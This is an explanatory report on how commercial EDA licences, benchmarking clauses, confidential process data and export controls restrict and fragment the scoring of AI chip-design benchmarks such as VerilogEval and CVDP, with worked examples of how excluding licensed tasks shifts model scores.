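# How licensed tools and closed data fragment AI evaluation in technical fields

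## How a tool-scored benchmark works and where licences enter

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. On a multiple-choice test, the rule is an answer key. In chip design, chemistry, engineering and computer security, a key is often not enough because many answers can be right. Evaluators then pass the answer to a program that simulates the circuit, solves the equations or runs the code. The scoring tool is the program whose output determines whether an answer passes or how well it does.

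A scoring tool may be open or licensed. Anyone may run, inspect and share an open tool's source code, while a licensed tool can be used only under a vendor's contract, even if an academic gets it free. Both kinds exist in electronic design automation (EDA), the software that engineers use to design and check chips. Kahng (2022), in *A Mixed Open-Source and Proprietary EDA Commons for Education and Prototyping*, argues that they complement each other because only commercial tools approved by the chip factory give correct results for the most advanced manufacturing processes, while open tools are easier to obtain, change and copy. An evaluator who picks the commercial tool may therefore get closer to industrial practice but exclude some people who could check the result.

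### From a specification to a score

The prompts given to models in *Revisiting VerilogEval* (Pinckney, Batten and colleagues, 2024) include a worked example of a circuit that adds one to a number, which is small enough to follow by hand. The written specification asks for an eight-bit input and an eight-bit output equal to the input plus one. Each bit is a wire that carries a 0 or a 1, so eight bits can hold 256 values.

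The model answers in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. After a few lines that name the wires, the whole design is `assign out = in_ + 1;`. This line describes a permanent circuit that adds 1 to the input and responds whenever the input changes, though it looks like ordinary software. Engineers call code at this level of detail register-transfer level (RTL) code.

The next step is to run a model of the circuit in a program called a simulator to see how it behaves. VerilogEval, a set of 156 small problems from a teaching website, uses the open simulator Icarus Verilog. A test program puts values on the input wires and compares the output with that of a reference solution. For the adder, 5 should give 6, and eight ones should give eight zeros because the sum overflows. The tests are more useful if the AI cannot see them. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and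 colleagues, 2025) introduced the newer CVDP benchmark, which hides both the tests and the reference solution. A tester could try all 256 inputs to the adder, but a circuit with two 32-bit inputs has 2^64 combinations, which is too many to try, so a pass means only that the tests found no fault. Some benchmarks replace simulation with a mathematical proof that the new circuit matches the reference for every input.

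To become hardware, a design that simulates correctly must still go through synthesis, the automatic translation of RTL into a network of logic gates, much as a compiler translates source code. The synthesis tool chooses from a library of gates that a particular manufacturing process can produce. These libraries accompany the process design kit (PDK), a factory's data on what it can make. Some legal Verilog, such as a command to print a message on the screen, has no counterpart in gates. *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation* (Fu, Karri and colleagues, 2026) collected 32,320 attempts from 32 models and found 195 that Icarus could read but the open synthesis tool Yosys could not turn into gates.

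The synthesis tools then report power, performance and area (PPA), where performance means speed. These figures can differ widely between circuits that do the same thing. Susan, Shivaranjani and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE-RTL*, synthesised several correct AI designs with Cadence Genus, a licensed tool, and a library for a 65-nanometre process. One task was a PID controller, a circuit that keeps something like a motor at a set value. The reference design took up 4,828 square micrometres and drew 0.424 milliwatts. The version from RTLCoder, a model specialised in RTL, took up 4,329 square micrometres and drew 0.138 milliwatts. Claude's version took up 27,382 square micrometres, more than five times the area of the reference, and drew 1.284 milliwatts, although it had passed the same equivalence check and ran just as fast.

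Benchmarks usually turn such figures into a comparison with the reference. *TuRTLe* (Garcia-Gasulla, Albertí-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025) scores each measurement as 2 − min(p/g, 2), where p is the design's value and g is the reference's. A design that equals the reference gets 1. One that is twice as large, slow or power-hungry gets 0, as does one that failed an earlier step. The benchmark averages the results for power, delay and area over all attempts and multiplies by 100. On the PID figures (the delays are 3.30 nanoseconds for the reference and 3.24 for both AI designs), the formula gives RTLCoder about 127 and Claude about 34.

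Each check is a proxy metric, a measure used in place of the one that matters because it is easier to obtain: a passed simulation for a correct circuit, or estimated area after synthesis for the area of a manufactured chip. Fu and colleagues compared simulation pass rates with a score for hardware quality and found the pass rate 7.5 points higher on average. Part of that gap arises because a passing design can lose quality points in their system but can't gain extra ones. The changes in rank are better evidence that the two measures differ. GPT-5.4-Pro, for example, came ninth by pass rate and second by quality. The quality score is also a proxy, and Fu and colleagues expect commercial tools to give different areas and delays from the open ones they used.

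### Four places for a restricted part

Licences enter most obviously through the scoring tool. In optimisation, an AI translates a practical problem, such as a delivery plan, into equations. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) scores the translation by running it in Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for the best solution the equations allow. In chip design, three of the CVDP benchmark's task categories need a licensed Cadence simulator.

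An AI agent may also call a restricted tool while it works, even if the scoring is open. Security analysts use decompilers to turn a finished program back into readable source code, and several AI systems start from a conventional decompiler's output and improve it. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) includes two such systems that build on the open Ghidra and others that build on the commercial Hex-Rays. An outsider without Hex-Rays can't produce the input that the second group needs.

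The data can also be restricted, whether it is the tasks themselves or the manufacturing data behind the measurements. Chhabria, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward an ML EDA Commons* that non-disclosure agreements limit access to PDKs and that RTL designs are often proprietary. A chemistry benchmark would have the same problem if its questions came from a subscription-only crystal-structure database.

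The last place a licence can enter is the reference result, the figure that an AI's score has to match or beat. In the security benchmark *DecompileBench* (2025), the reference is Hex-Rays, whose output recompiled successfully at a rate of 0.583, compared with 0.582 for GPT-4o-mini. Researchers can cite the Hex-Rays figure without the tool, but they need a copy to reproduce it.

### What outsiders may want to do

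How much a restriction hinders outsiders depends on what they want to do. They may want to reproduce a published score, which means obtaining it again from the same materials and method. Those with a new model may want to know how it would rank. Others may want to inspect how a score is produced, including why a given answer failed. Those who doubt the benchmark may want to test whether it measures what it is claimed to measure.

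| Restricted part | Rerun a score | Score a new model | Inspect how a score arises | Test what the benchmark measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring tool | Blocked without a licence | Blocked without a licence | Limited to logs and manuals, even with a licence | Possible with a licence, using answers known to be good or bad |
| Tool the AI calls | Possible for saved answers, not for a fresh run | Possible if the new model can do without the tool | Possible for the scoring, not for the tool's contribution | Hard, because the AI's skill and the tool's are mixed |
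| Task or manufacturing data | Blocked for every step that uses the data | Only through whoever holds the data | Blocked for individual tasks or measurements | Mostly blocked: outsiders cannot look for faulty tasks |
| Reference result | Possible for the AI's figure, not the reference's | Possible if the reference figure is public | Blocked for the reference's half of the comparison | Blocked on whether the reference is a fair one |

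A single benchmark can use both open and licensed tools. Susan and colleagues released their prompts, scripts and logs, and their equivalence check runs on the open-source tool Yosys, so anyone can repeat the pass-or-fail half of the study. Repeating the area and power figures requires a licence for Genus and access to the 65-nanometre library.

Public leaderboards can help with the first three aims. The Silicon Integration Initiative (Si2), an industry body for chip-design standards, opened one in July 2026. *Introducing the LBC-bench Leaderboard* (Berke, 2026) describes how outsiders can examine how a score was produced, run the same evaluation on their own machines and submit results for their own models. But the leaderboard uses CVDP, so some tasks still require a simulator licence even though the leaderboard code is open.

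Testing what a benchmark measures is a different task, and licences may have little to do with it. Optimisation benchmarks often compare the solver's best value with a known correct value, but *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) warns that a correct value does not guarantee a correct model. Suppose an AI leaves out the weight limit on a delivery truck and the test shipment happens to be light. Either Gurobi or a free solver would still return the right cost, and someone would have to read the equations to notice the missing limit.

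Reading of this kind does find errors when the material is public. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues had to correct the reference solutions for six problems in VerilogEval and four in RTLLM, another set of chip-design tasks, and they dropped two more RTLLM problems. Outsiders could not have done this if the reference solutions had been closed.

### Fragmentation and its other causes

Evaluators who cannot share tools and data tend to use whatever they can get, so their results stop being comparable. Fragmentation here means that scores share a benchmark name or a task, but nobody can put them on one scale. Chhabria and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the scattering of research efforts and resources across the field.

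Two studies measured designs for RTLLM tasks in ways that make their results hard to compare. *LLM-VeriPPA* (2025) used the licensed Synopsys Design Compiler with the ASAP7 PDK, which models a 7-nanometre process. *VeriAgent* (2026) used the open tools Yosys and OpenROAD with a 45-nanometre library. Gates at 45 nanometres are much larger, so we can't tell from the raw areas which AI wrote the better circuit. The licence is not the main obstacle, because ASAP7 is open and both teams could have used the same process without paying. The studies also used different numbers of designs, 29 in one and 50 in the other.

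Susan and colleagues acknowledge the same problem. They call direct numerical comparison between their results and TuRTLe's "not meaningful" because the two evaluations used different tasks, models, protocols and implementation tools. Only the difference in tools has much to do with licences.

The same measurements can be scored on different scales. Fu and colleagues add half the area ratio to half the delay ratio, with a small penalty for extra warnings, then divide 100 by the result and cap the score at 100. RTLCoder's PID controller, which scored 127 under the TuRTLe formula, would score 100 under this one if it produced no extra warnings. Fu and colleagues' formula leaves out power, so the controller's large power saving doesn't affect its score.

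Prompts also affect scores, sometimes by a lot. *VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on the same problems in several prompt styles. On the second version of VerilogEval, with the same open simulator throughout, GPT-5 nano's chance of at least one success in ten attempts changed by at most one point. For VeriThoughts-14B, a model trained specially for Verilog, one change of style lowered that chance by more than 31 points. A gap that size would obscure many differences between tools.

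Sampling also affects scores, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. Gemini-3-Pro, the top model in the study by Fu and colleagues, has a quality score of 85.1 if the evaluator keeps the best of five attempts and 78.5 for an average single attempt. Smaller differences may not be meaningful. When Pinckney and colleagues reran GPT-4 on VerilogEval with slightly altered line breaks and punctuation, its score fell from 43.5% to 41.6%, which they attributed to measurement noise.

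Software versions are probably the easiest cause to overlook. NVlabs' *VerilogEval Overview* specifies version 12 of Icarus and states that version 13, then in development, is not supported. It also separates the original benchmark from the 2024 revision, which reworded the prompts. The agent in *VeriTrace* (2026) solves 100% of the revised set, after its developers adjusted one problem whose test did not match its description. According to Si2's *Summary and Key Improvements in CVDP 1.1.0*, the June 2026 release of CVDP moved to stable versions of its open tools and added 100 problems, so a CVDP score reported without a version number could now refer to either test.

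Simulators, including open ones, also have bugs. *GI-RTL-Fuzz* (2026) ran generated circuits through Icarus, the open simulator Verilator and the commercial ModelSim to look for disagreements. In one case Icarus rejected a valid block of code that the other two accepted, so a benchmark that used Icarus would fail a correct answer containing that block. In another, Verilator accepted an illegal expression that the other two rejected.

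To show that a licensed tool caused the gap between two scores, an evaluator has to change only the tool and keep the prompts, number of attempts, task version and scoring formula fixed. Susan and colleagues list this kind of cross-tool replication as future work.

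## What licences, confidentiality agreements and export rules forbid

Vendors of commercial electronic design automation (EDA) software restrict comparisons between products more directly than almost anything else a researcher might do. A test that changes only the scoring tool is such a comparison, because it puts two products' results side by side. Vendors also set rules on who may run the software, for what purpose and on which machines. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, keep their manufacturing data confidential, and the US government limits who may receive some of the software.

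Vendors and their distributors post many of these contracts online. The posted versions contain the vendor's default terms, and an individual laboratory may have negotiated different ones.

### Who may use a tool, for what and where

Universities usually get EDA tools cheaply or free, in return for narrower rights. Cadence's *Academic Use Terms and Conditions Addendum for CMC* (2024) covers software that universities get through CMC, a Canadian organisation that supports academic chip design. Only the university's own students, teachers and researchers may use the tools, and only for teaching or for non-commercial research that they publish. A collaborator at another institution counts as a third party and may not log in.

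A university also may not use the tools for a project whose sponsor gets commercial rights to the results, or an option on them. Cadence extends this ban to some government-funded work, including projects that mainly develop technology for an agency. An AI company that pays a university to test its chip-design model with these tools would therefore have to avoid taking such rights in return.

Under its general licence terms, Synopsys lets customers use an "evaluation licence" only to decide whether to buy the product, so benchmark authors cannot use one for their work. Anyone who breaks that rule owes the full list price of a permanent licence plus maintenance.

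The ordinary Synopsys licence covers a single site, whose buildings must be within five miles of one another. Employees may work from home if they live within 50 miles, and companies can pay for wider rights. A stricter "node-locked" licence lets one person at a time run one copy of the program, and that person must be physically at the named machine. This is a poor fit for AI benchmarks, which score thousands of answers. At one minute per attempt, a single copy would need more than 22 days to process the 32,320 attempts in the study by Fu and colleagues.

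Synopsys' *Cloud Services Agreement* by default prevents a licensed laboratory from getting round these limits by scoring everybody else's designs. A customer may not run the product as a service for outsiders, or use it or its output to create, modify or simulate designs for third parties. An organiser would need Synopsys to agree to an exception before offering such a service.

### What customers may publish

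A benchmarking clause is a licence term that forbids customers from publishing measurements of a product without the vendor's consent. The wording varies between contracts in ways that matter for AI evaluation. Microchip (2025), a maker of programmable chips, ships its design software with a synthesis tool from Synopsys, so its customers must accept two such clauses.

| Contract | What the customer may not do | Would it cover an AI test that uses the tool for scoring? |
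|---|---|---|
| Synopsys, cloud agreement | Disclose "the results of any benchmarking" of a product, or use it "for benchmarking purposes" | Possibly, because of the second phrase |
| Synopsys licence in the Microchip package | Disclose the results of benchmarking the product | Only if the AI's scores count as measurements of the tool |
| Microchip, own software | Conduct "any benchmark testing using" the software | Yes, on a literal reading |
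| Cadence, academic addendum | Compare the product or its output with competing tools | Not if the study makes no comparison with a rival tool |

A researcher who uses Microchip's software to rank five language models is conducting benchmark testing with that software. The licence's clause on benchmark testing is not limited to tests of Microchip's own product, though Microchip may not have had AI in mind when it wrote the clause.

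Customers have complained about this vagueness for years. In *Your mileage may vary. A lot*, an open letter to the heads of the three largest EDA companies, Faes (2011) listed remarks an engineer might make in public. One gave the chip resources a tool had used for a particular circuit. Another blamed a bug in the tool for a problem with a finished chip. Faes thought that only the first was obviously a benchmark result, but that a company's lawyers might object to the second as well. He had an interest in the matter, since he ran a small EDA company and wanted to be able to compare products. But his complaint about the wording still applies, because the Synopsys sentence he quoted appears unchanged in Microchip's December 2025 package.

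Cadence also bars universities from disclosing designs or output "generated or validated" with its tools, apart from some listed exceptions such as confidential prototype manufacture. Read literally, this means that a university that checks an AI model's Verilog with a Cadence simulator cannot post that Verilog for others to inspect, because it has been validated with the tool. This is probably stricter than Cadence intends, since the same addendum requires researchers to publish their work. However, the addendum lets Cadence have material removed from their papers if Cadence decides that it reveals confidential information or breaks the rules on use.

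### From a database test to a standard clause

Benchmarking clauses are often called DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist who opposed them. In 1982 DeWitt, then an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin, built one of the first parallel databases, which split work among several processors. He, Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill wrote a test called the Wisconsin Benchmark. They ran it on several databases, found that Oracle's product was very slow, and published the results.

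*DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002) gives DeWitt's account of what followed. Larry Ellison, the head of Oracle, called the chair of DeWitt's department and demanded that the university fire him, but it did not. DeWitt recalled that "everybody soon inserted this clause," except for IBM. He was recalling a dispute he had been part of twenty years earlier, but the clause certainly spread.

In *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking*, Olsson and Xin describe the DeWitt clause as standard in most database vendors' licences. They consider it a primary reason research papers compare anonymous systems under labels such as "DBMS-X". Readers can't rerun these tests because they don't know which product to run.

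Olsson and Xin were writing for the database company Databricks, which dropped its own benchmarking clause in 2021. It also added a reciprocal term, under which a competitor that benchmarks Databricks can no longer use its own clause to stop Databricks from testing and naming that competitor in return. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services have similar terms. Researchers benefit from this openness, though it also suited Databricks, which had just set an official speed record.

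The best-known legal challenge came from outside the database business. Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, threatened *Network World* magazine with legal action over a product review it disliked. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the company over its licence terms and won in January 2003. Network Associates said it would appeal.

The case shows that a state can successfully challenge a clause of this kind, but it does not release EDA researchers from similar clauses in their own contracts. The ruling concerned one company's terms in one state. Synopsys sends disputes to courts in Santa Clara County, California, and Microchip to courts in Maricopa County, Arizona, where judges do not have to follow a New York decision. A judge may also treat a university that signs a contract for discounted specialist tools differently from a member of the public who buys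 antivirus software.

A vendor may not need to go to court to enforce its licence. Microchip's licence ends immediately, without notice, if the customer breaks any of the terms. For a laboratory that uses the same software in all its other projects, losing it could be worse than a lawsuit.

### Measuring the AI or measuring the tool

Most AI researchers who use these tools do so to measure which model writes better circuits, not to evaluate the tools themselves. They run into restrictions when they check one tool's measurements against another's.

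Suppose two AIs, A and B, each write code for the same circuit. One synthesis tool produces circuits of 100 square micrometres from A's code and 120 from B's, and a second tool produces circuits of 110 and 130. Either tool's figures are enough to show that A's circuit is smaller. Together, they also show that the first tool produced a smaller circuit than the second from each AI's code. A researcher who publishes both sets of figures, perhaps only to confirm that A's circuit is smaller with either tool, has therefore also published a small competitive test of the two products.

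Authors can state what they were trying to measure. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) used Cadence tools to compare ways of arranging a chip's large blocks, and stated in a footnote that it did not benchmark the tools. Such a disclaimer is harder to defend when a paper lists the results of two rival tools side by side.

Cadence's definition clearly covers a comparison with Synopsys. Whether it covers a comparison with the open tool Yosys is less clear, because Yosys is free but a laboratory could still use it in place of a Cadence product.

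A cautious evaluator could publish only the ratio of the two AIs' circuit areas under each tool. In the example, B's circuit is 1.20 times the size of A's with the first tool and 1.18 times with the second. These ratios show that A leads under both tools without revealing which tool produced the smaller circuits. But readers would not see the raw areas, and the evaluator would still need to ask whether the vendor regards a ratio as a benchmark result.

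A paper that names two commercial tools and prints their figures is not evidence of wrongdoing, because the researchers may have obtained consent or worked under a different contract. Nobody can count the comparisons that researchers ran but did not publish, or never ran.

### Competitors and AI training

Both large vendors try to stop their software from helping rivals. Cadence forbids universities from letting anyone use its tools' output to improve a competing tool. Synopsys forbids customers from using a product or its output to "develop or enhance" anything that competes with a Synopsys product or service. The terms for Synopsys' ZeBu and ProtoLink, specialised hardware for testing designs before manufacture, contain a similar ban and another benchmarking clause.

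Neither Cadence's addendum nor the list of restrictions in Synopsys' cloud agreement mentions training AI, but the ban on helping competitors could still apply to it. A developer might train a model on thousands of synthesis reports, or reward it each time the tool reports a smaller area. In both cases the tool's output improves the model, and if the model competes with something the vendor sells, the developer may be breaching the ban. The overlap is likely to grow, since Synopsys was already promoting its own AI-driven products to investors in June 2025, according to *Synopsys at Bank of America Conference* (2025).

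An evaluator who only scores models seems safer, but many evaluators also release their data. Synopsys restricts what its customers allow others to do as well as what they do themselves. If an evaluator published an archive of tool reports so that outsiders could check a benchmark, any company could also use it to train a model.

### The vendors' reasons

Vendors give trade secrets as one reason for secrecy. An older Cadence academic agreement, for example, has the user acknowledge that the product "contains trade secrets or confidential information". Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to forbid copying and reverse engineering, but a weaker reason to keep a single area figure private, because a rival could learn almost nothing about how the program works from one number. With enough examples of a tool's inputs and outputs, though, a rival could train a model to imitate parts of it,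 so machine learning probably strengthens the vendors' case for keeping large collections of figures private.

Another defence is that bad tests mislead people. In 2003, a Microsoft employee argued that the benchmarking clause for one of the company's software components protected the product from contrived tests by people who ignored the published advice on using it.

It is reasonable to worry that testers will blame a tool for a fault in its settings. Jung, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *IEEE CEDA DATC*, give an example from open software. OpenRCX, a program that estimates the electrical resistance and capacitance of a chip's wires, had agreed well with a commercial tool for years. Then another open project, OpenLane, changed the tables that guide OpenRCX, and the agreement became much worse in that version. Anyone who tested only that version would have blamed OpenRCX itself. Jung and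 colleagues could trace the fault because the tables were public, so their example supports publishing a test's settings more than it supports suppressing the results.

Support also costs money, and academic customers pay little. Cadence provides maintenance to universities only at its own discretion and has each university appoint one person to handle all questions. The cost of helping inexperienced users could explain limits on who may use a tool, but it has little to do with limits on what they may publish.

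### Shared scripts

An engineer controls an EDA tool with a script, usually written in Tcl, that sets which files the tool reads, how fast the circuit should run and how much effort goes into shrinking it. Two laboratories with the same tool can get different circuit areas from the same Verilog if their scripts differ. For a long time researchers could not freely publish these scripts, so even a reader with a licence might have been unable to repeat their results.

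Cadence changed its policy in 2022. Jung and colleagues called the change "very significant" and released scripts for two sequences of Cadence tools, along with one for open tools. By March 2023, Cheng and colleagues had thanked both Cadence and Synopsys for policy changes that let them share their methods and results. They had discussed the problem with the vendors, which suggests that researchers can sometimes get terms changed by asking.

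The change mainly helps people who already have a licence. Others can read a script and perhaps spot a mistake in it, but they can't run it. Jung and colleagues note that although students wrote their scripts, Cadence still holds the copyright in the underlying commands and reports. The contracts from 2024 and 2025 also still contain the benchmarking clauses.

Even a licence holder with the right script may not be able to repeat an old result. Synopsys supports only the latest version of a product and the one before it. It may also change the features of products it hosts in its own cloud at any time, as long as it does not materially reduce what they can do. A team that scored an AI on the hosted service and repeated the test a year later could be using a tool with different features under the same name.

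*NSF Integrated Circuit Research, Education and Workforce Development Workshop Final Report* (Guthaus, Batten and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of how these restrictions affect research. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) sponsored the workshop, which more than 70 people attended online in October 2021 and a smaller group attended in California in May 2022. According to the report, most academic EDA licences forbid benchmarking comparisons. The report also says that when some universities tried to modify and share the vendors' "flows", the sequences of tools and scripts that turn code into a chip layout, companies threatened to revoke the universities' licences to keep the information from competitors.

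Guthaus and colleagues name no company or university in connection with these threats, so it is hard to judge how often they happened. Both meetings took place before Jung and colleagues reported Cadence's new policy in October 2022, so the complaint about sharing may be partly out of date, though the complaint about benchmarking does not seem to be.

The report also criticises the NSF. Federal rules require researchers to share the data others need to validate their findings, and Guthaus and colleagues argue that in chip design this should include tools and flows. Researchers can't give away a program that belongs to Cadence, so strict enforcement would push publicly funded work towards open tools. But many reviewers don't accept comparisons with open tools as "state of the art", so researchers may have to choose between a result that anyone can repeat and one that is easier to publish.

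### Confidential manufacturing data

A synthesis tool needs a PDK and a gate library to produce realistic figures, but the tool's licence does not cover them. A Synopsys cloud customer, for example, must get a licence directly from the foundry before working with its files.

In their workshop report, Guthaus and colleagues write that many foundries want a commitment to manufacture a chip before they hand over a PDK, or give out only limited information until then. Guthaus and colleagues accept this as legitimate, since foundries don't want to risk leaks or waste time on projects that go nowhere. But designers need the PDK to decide whether a project is worth manufacturing. An AI evaluator is worse placed, with hundreds of trial circuits to measure and no intention of manufacturing any of them.

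Some foundries also impose a one-year "cooldown period" on users who want to switch to a comparable process from a competitor. That would delay a study of whether an AI's designs work on both companies' processes. Many universities refuse to sign foundries' agreements because of their terms on ownership, liability and export control. Access then depends on which professors have connections in industry.

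Even people who sign a confidentiality agreement may see only part of the data. Foundries and other suppliers often provide gate libraries and memories as "black boxes", which include the outer dimensions and behaviour but not the internal layout. An evaluator could use such a library to measure a circuit's area but could not check how the supplier got the figures for each gate.

Open PDKs avoid the secrecy but are somewhat less realistic. ASAP7 and FreePDK45 imitate modern processes but do not match any real factory's process, so nobody can build a chip with them. SkyWater's open 130-nanometre kit describes a real process, but one much older than those used for leading AI chips. The word "open" is also sometimes used loosely. Guthaus and colleagues include teaching kits from Synopsys and Cadence that are free for academics but work only with proprietary tools, and ASAP7 itself was at first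 restricted to non-commercial use.

### Export rules

A vendor can waive its benchmarking clause for a researcher who asks, but it can't waive export controls. Synopsys requires customers to obey US export controls, which cover some of its software and technology on national security grounds. Without a government licence or an exemption, customers may not transfer the controlled items to nationals of certain countries, including China. Because the rule depends on nationality, two students in the same American laboratory may have different rights to the same tool.

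Guthaus and colleagues report that, for the most advanced manufacturing processes, export rules forced some teachers to run two versions of one course, one with a commercial process design kit (PDK) and the other with an open PDK that no factory can use. Which version a student took depended on national origin, visa status or even whether the student was in the United States at the time. Chip area figures from the two versions would not be comparable, even if every student submitted the same Verilog.

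Access can also change suddenly for a whole country. Synopsys halted shipments to China in 2025 after unexpected restrictions from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls, which lasted from May to July. According to *Synopsys at Bank of America Conference*, the company was still asking the government in early June to clarify and perhaps adjust the restrictions. During that time, a research group in China might not have received the software even if it had the money for a licence and Synopsys' consent to publish.

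## Benchmark tasks that only licence holders can score

NVIDIA released CVDP in June 2025 with 783 problems, 255 of them in three categories that need Cadence's Xcelium simulator. Pinckney and colleagues disclose this requirement in the body of their paper, where they write that CVDP uses open tools "where possible". In the abstract they write only that evaluation "uses open-source tools and model scoring infrastructure", so a reader of the abstract alone would expect to score every task for free. They also thank Cadence for the licences they used to collect the verification problems.

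### What the licensed tasks test

All three categories cover verification, which means checking whether a design does what its specification requires. The AI writes tests in these categories, while in the rest of CVDP it mostly writes, changes or repairs circuits.

In category cid12, the AI receives a test plan and must write stimulus, which is code that feeds values into a circuit without checking the output. For the eight-bit adder described earlier, good stimulus would include 255, the input that makes the sum overflow. In category cid13, the AI must write a checker, which for the adder would compare each output with the input plus one. In category cid14, it must write assertions, which are statements that must hold the whole time the circuit runs. A simple one for the adder is "Whenever the input is 255, the output is 0." Many assertions also involve time, for example that a memory must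 respond to each request within four clock cycles.

Pinckney and colleagues don't explain why these categories need Xcelium. A likely reason is that open simulators have supported only part of the language for assertions and only some measures of coverage (how much of a circuit the tests exercise).

Verification takes more than half of typical chip development time, according to Wan, Wong and colleagues in *FIXME*, a verification benchmark with 747 tasks. The researchers had AI models write reference models, which are versions of a circuit that engineers use to predict its correct behaviour. They checked these with the original tests and then with tests that experts had improved. The original tests missed roughly 30% of the errors.

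*FIXME* has the same licence problem, because Wan and colleagues used Synopsys VCS, another commercial simulator, to select their designs and measure coverage. A laboratory with Xcelium but not VCS could score CVDP's verification problems, but it couldn't reproduce *FIXME*'s coverage figures with the same tool.

### How leaving tasks out changes a score

CVDP has 494 single-turn code-generation problems, in which the AI gets everything in one prompt and answers once. Of these, 189 need Xcelium, a licensed simulator, and 305 run on open tools. The other 66 problems that need a licence are among the 166 agentic ones, which are meant for AI systems that can inspect files and run tools. The remaining 123 problems are comprehension questions and don't need a simulator.

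Pinckney and colleagues published a pass rate for every category, so anyone can work out separate scores for the open and licensed problems. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the five open categories give

0.34 × 94 + 0.48 × 78 + 0.45 × 56 + 0.44 × 41 + 0.53 × 36 ≈ 132 problems,

or about 43% of 305. The same sum for the licensed categories gives about 33 problems out of 189, or 17.5%.

| Model | All 494 problems | 305 open problems | 189 licensed problems |
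|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.6% | 43.2% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.9% | 39.1% | 12.9% |
| o4-mini | 28.7% | 39.6% | 11.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.9% | 32.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.8% | 28.4% | 13.6% |

These models are well behind current ones, and their scores are useful here only to show the effect of dropping tasks. Every model in the table scores 6 to 11 points higher without the licensed problems.

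GPT-4.1 and o4-mini also swap places, but they are only half a point apart on the open problems, and rounding the published category scores to whole percentages could produce that gap by itself. The comparison between GPT-4.1 and Llama is more informative, because GPT-4.1 leads by almost 11 points on the open problems but is slightly behind on the licensed ones. A company choosing between those two models to write tests would learn little from the open score.

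The open score overstates how well these models do on the full benchmark, because the licensed problems all test one kind of work, the kind the models did worst. Pinckney and colleagues found that models often failed to write even valid testbench code, although it is in the same language as the circuits. They suggest the reason may be that testbenches are written as a series of steps, while circuit code describes things that all happen at once.

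The very low scores on checker problems may partly reflect which problems survived filtering. Pinckney and colleagues started with 1,313 problems and dropped 530, mostly because an AI judge rated them as ambiguous or inconsistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 23% of the checker problems in a single run before this filtering and averaged 6% afterwards. Stimulus and assertion problems were hard both before and after.

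### What an evaluator can say without the licence

Suppose an evaluator cannot score a share w of the tasks, and the AI scores s on the rest. Its score on the full benchmark then lies between (1 − w)s, if it would have failed every unscored task, and (1 − w)s + w, if it would have passed them all.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 43.2% on the single-turn problems that can be scored without a licence. The other 38.3% of the single-turn problems need one, so its full score lies between about 27%, if it fails all of them, and 65%, if it passes them all. The width of this range always equals the share of problems that need a licence. Running the open problems more times makes the score on them more precise but does not narrow the range.

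Comparing two models is harder still. If model A leads model B by d on the open tasks, that lead contributes (1 − w)d to the full score. In the worst case, B passes every missing task and A fails every one, so B gains w on A. A is therefore certain to lead overall only if d is greater than w/(1 − w), which here is 62 points, far more than the gap between any two models in the table.

An evaluator can narrow the range by assuming that the missing tasks are at least as hard for the AI as the ones it attempted. Its full score then can't be higher than s, and Claude's range shrinks to 27–43%. The 2025 results support this assumption for the models tested then, but it could easily be wrong for a system trained specially to write testbenches, so anyone who relies on it should say so.

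### How later papers describe the subset

Several 2026 papers report CVDP scores for open tasks only, and they differ in how clearly they tell the reader.

*ChipCraftBrain* (Eryilmaz, 2026) is the most explicit about which problems it covers. It describes a group of AI agents that write and revise Verilog. The abstract specifies the 302-problem "non-commercial" subset, and the body explains that another 187 single-turn problems require Xcelium. (Version 1.0.2 of CVDP has slightly fewer problems in some categories than the original CVDP paper lists.) The system solved 94.7% of the 302, with up to five rounds of correction for each. Its score on all 489 single-turn code-generation problems would be between about 58%, if it solved none of the other 187, and about 97%, if it solved them all.

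Even with this care, the missing tasks led to a mistake. Eryilmaz compares the 94.7% with 33.56% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet "on the same subset", but 33.56% is Claude's score on all 494 problems, including the licensed ones. Claude's category scores for the subset, in Eryilmaz's table, average about 43%. The gain is therefore about 52 points, not the 61 in the paper. Some of that gain comes from the rounds of correction, which Claude did not get, as Eryilmaz acknowledges.

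*ACE-RTL* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is less clear. Its abstract reports an improvement of up to 41 points "on the CVDP benchmark", but the team tested 262 problems in four open categories. The body of the paper lists those categories and leaves testbench generation to future work, without mentioning that this task needs a licence. The licence can't fully explain the selection, because Deng and colleagues also left out the code-improvement category, which runs on open tools. They work at NVIDIA, and Pinckney is one of them, so insiders report partial scores too.

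Du and Pinckney (2026), in *Trace2Skill*, chose 24 agentic CVDP problems that don't require commercial tools. The abstract mentions only hard CVDP tasks, but the body and a table caption state the restriction. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex each solved 12 of the 24, while the researchers' own starting agent solved 9. The researchers then worked on eight problems that their agent had failed and eventually solved six. CVDP originally had 100 agentic problems that didn't need Xcelium, so licensing doesn't explain most of the study's omissions.

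*Arch* (2026), which presents a hardware language designed with AI in mind, is the most misleading on this point. It describes CVDP as a benchmark that "provides 302 design problems", which is the size of the open subset. A reader who didn't already know CVDP would have no reason to suspect from that description that hundreds of other problems existed. The paper does disclose its own exclusions, naming the 15 problems it sets aside because they don't suit its language.

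### CVDP 1.1.0 and the LBC-bench leaderboard

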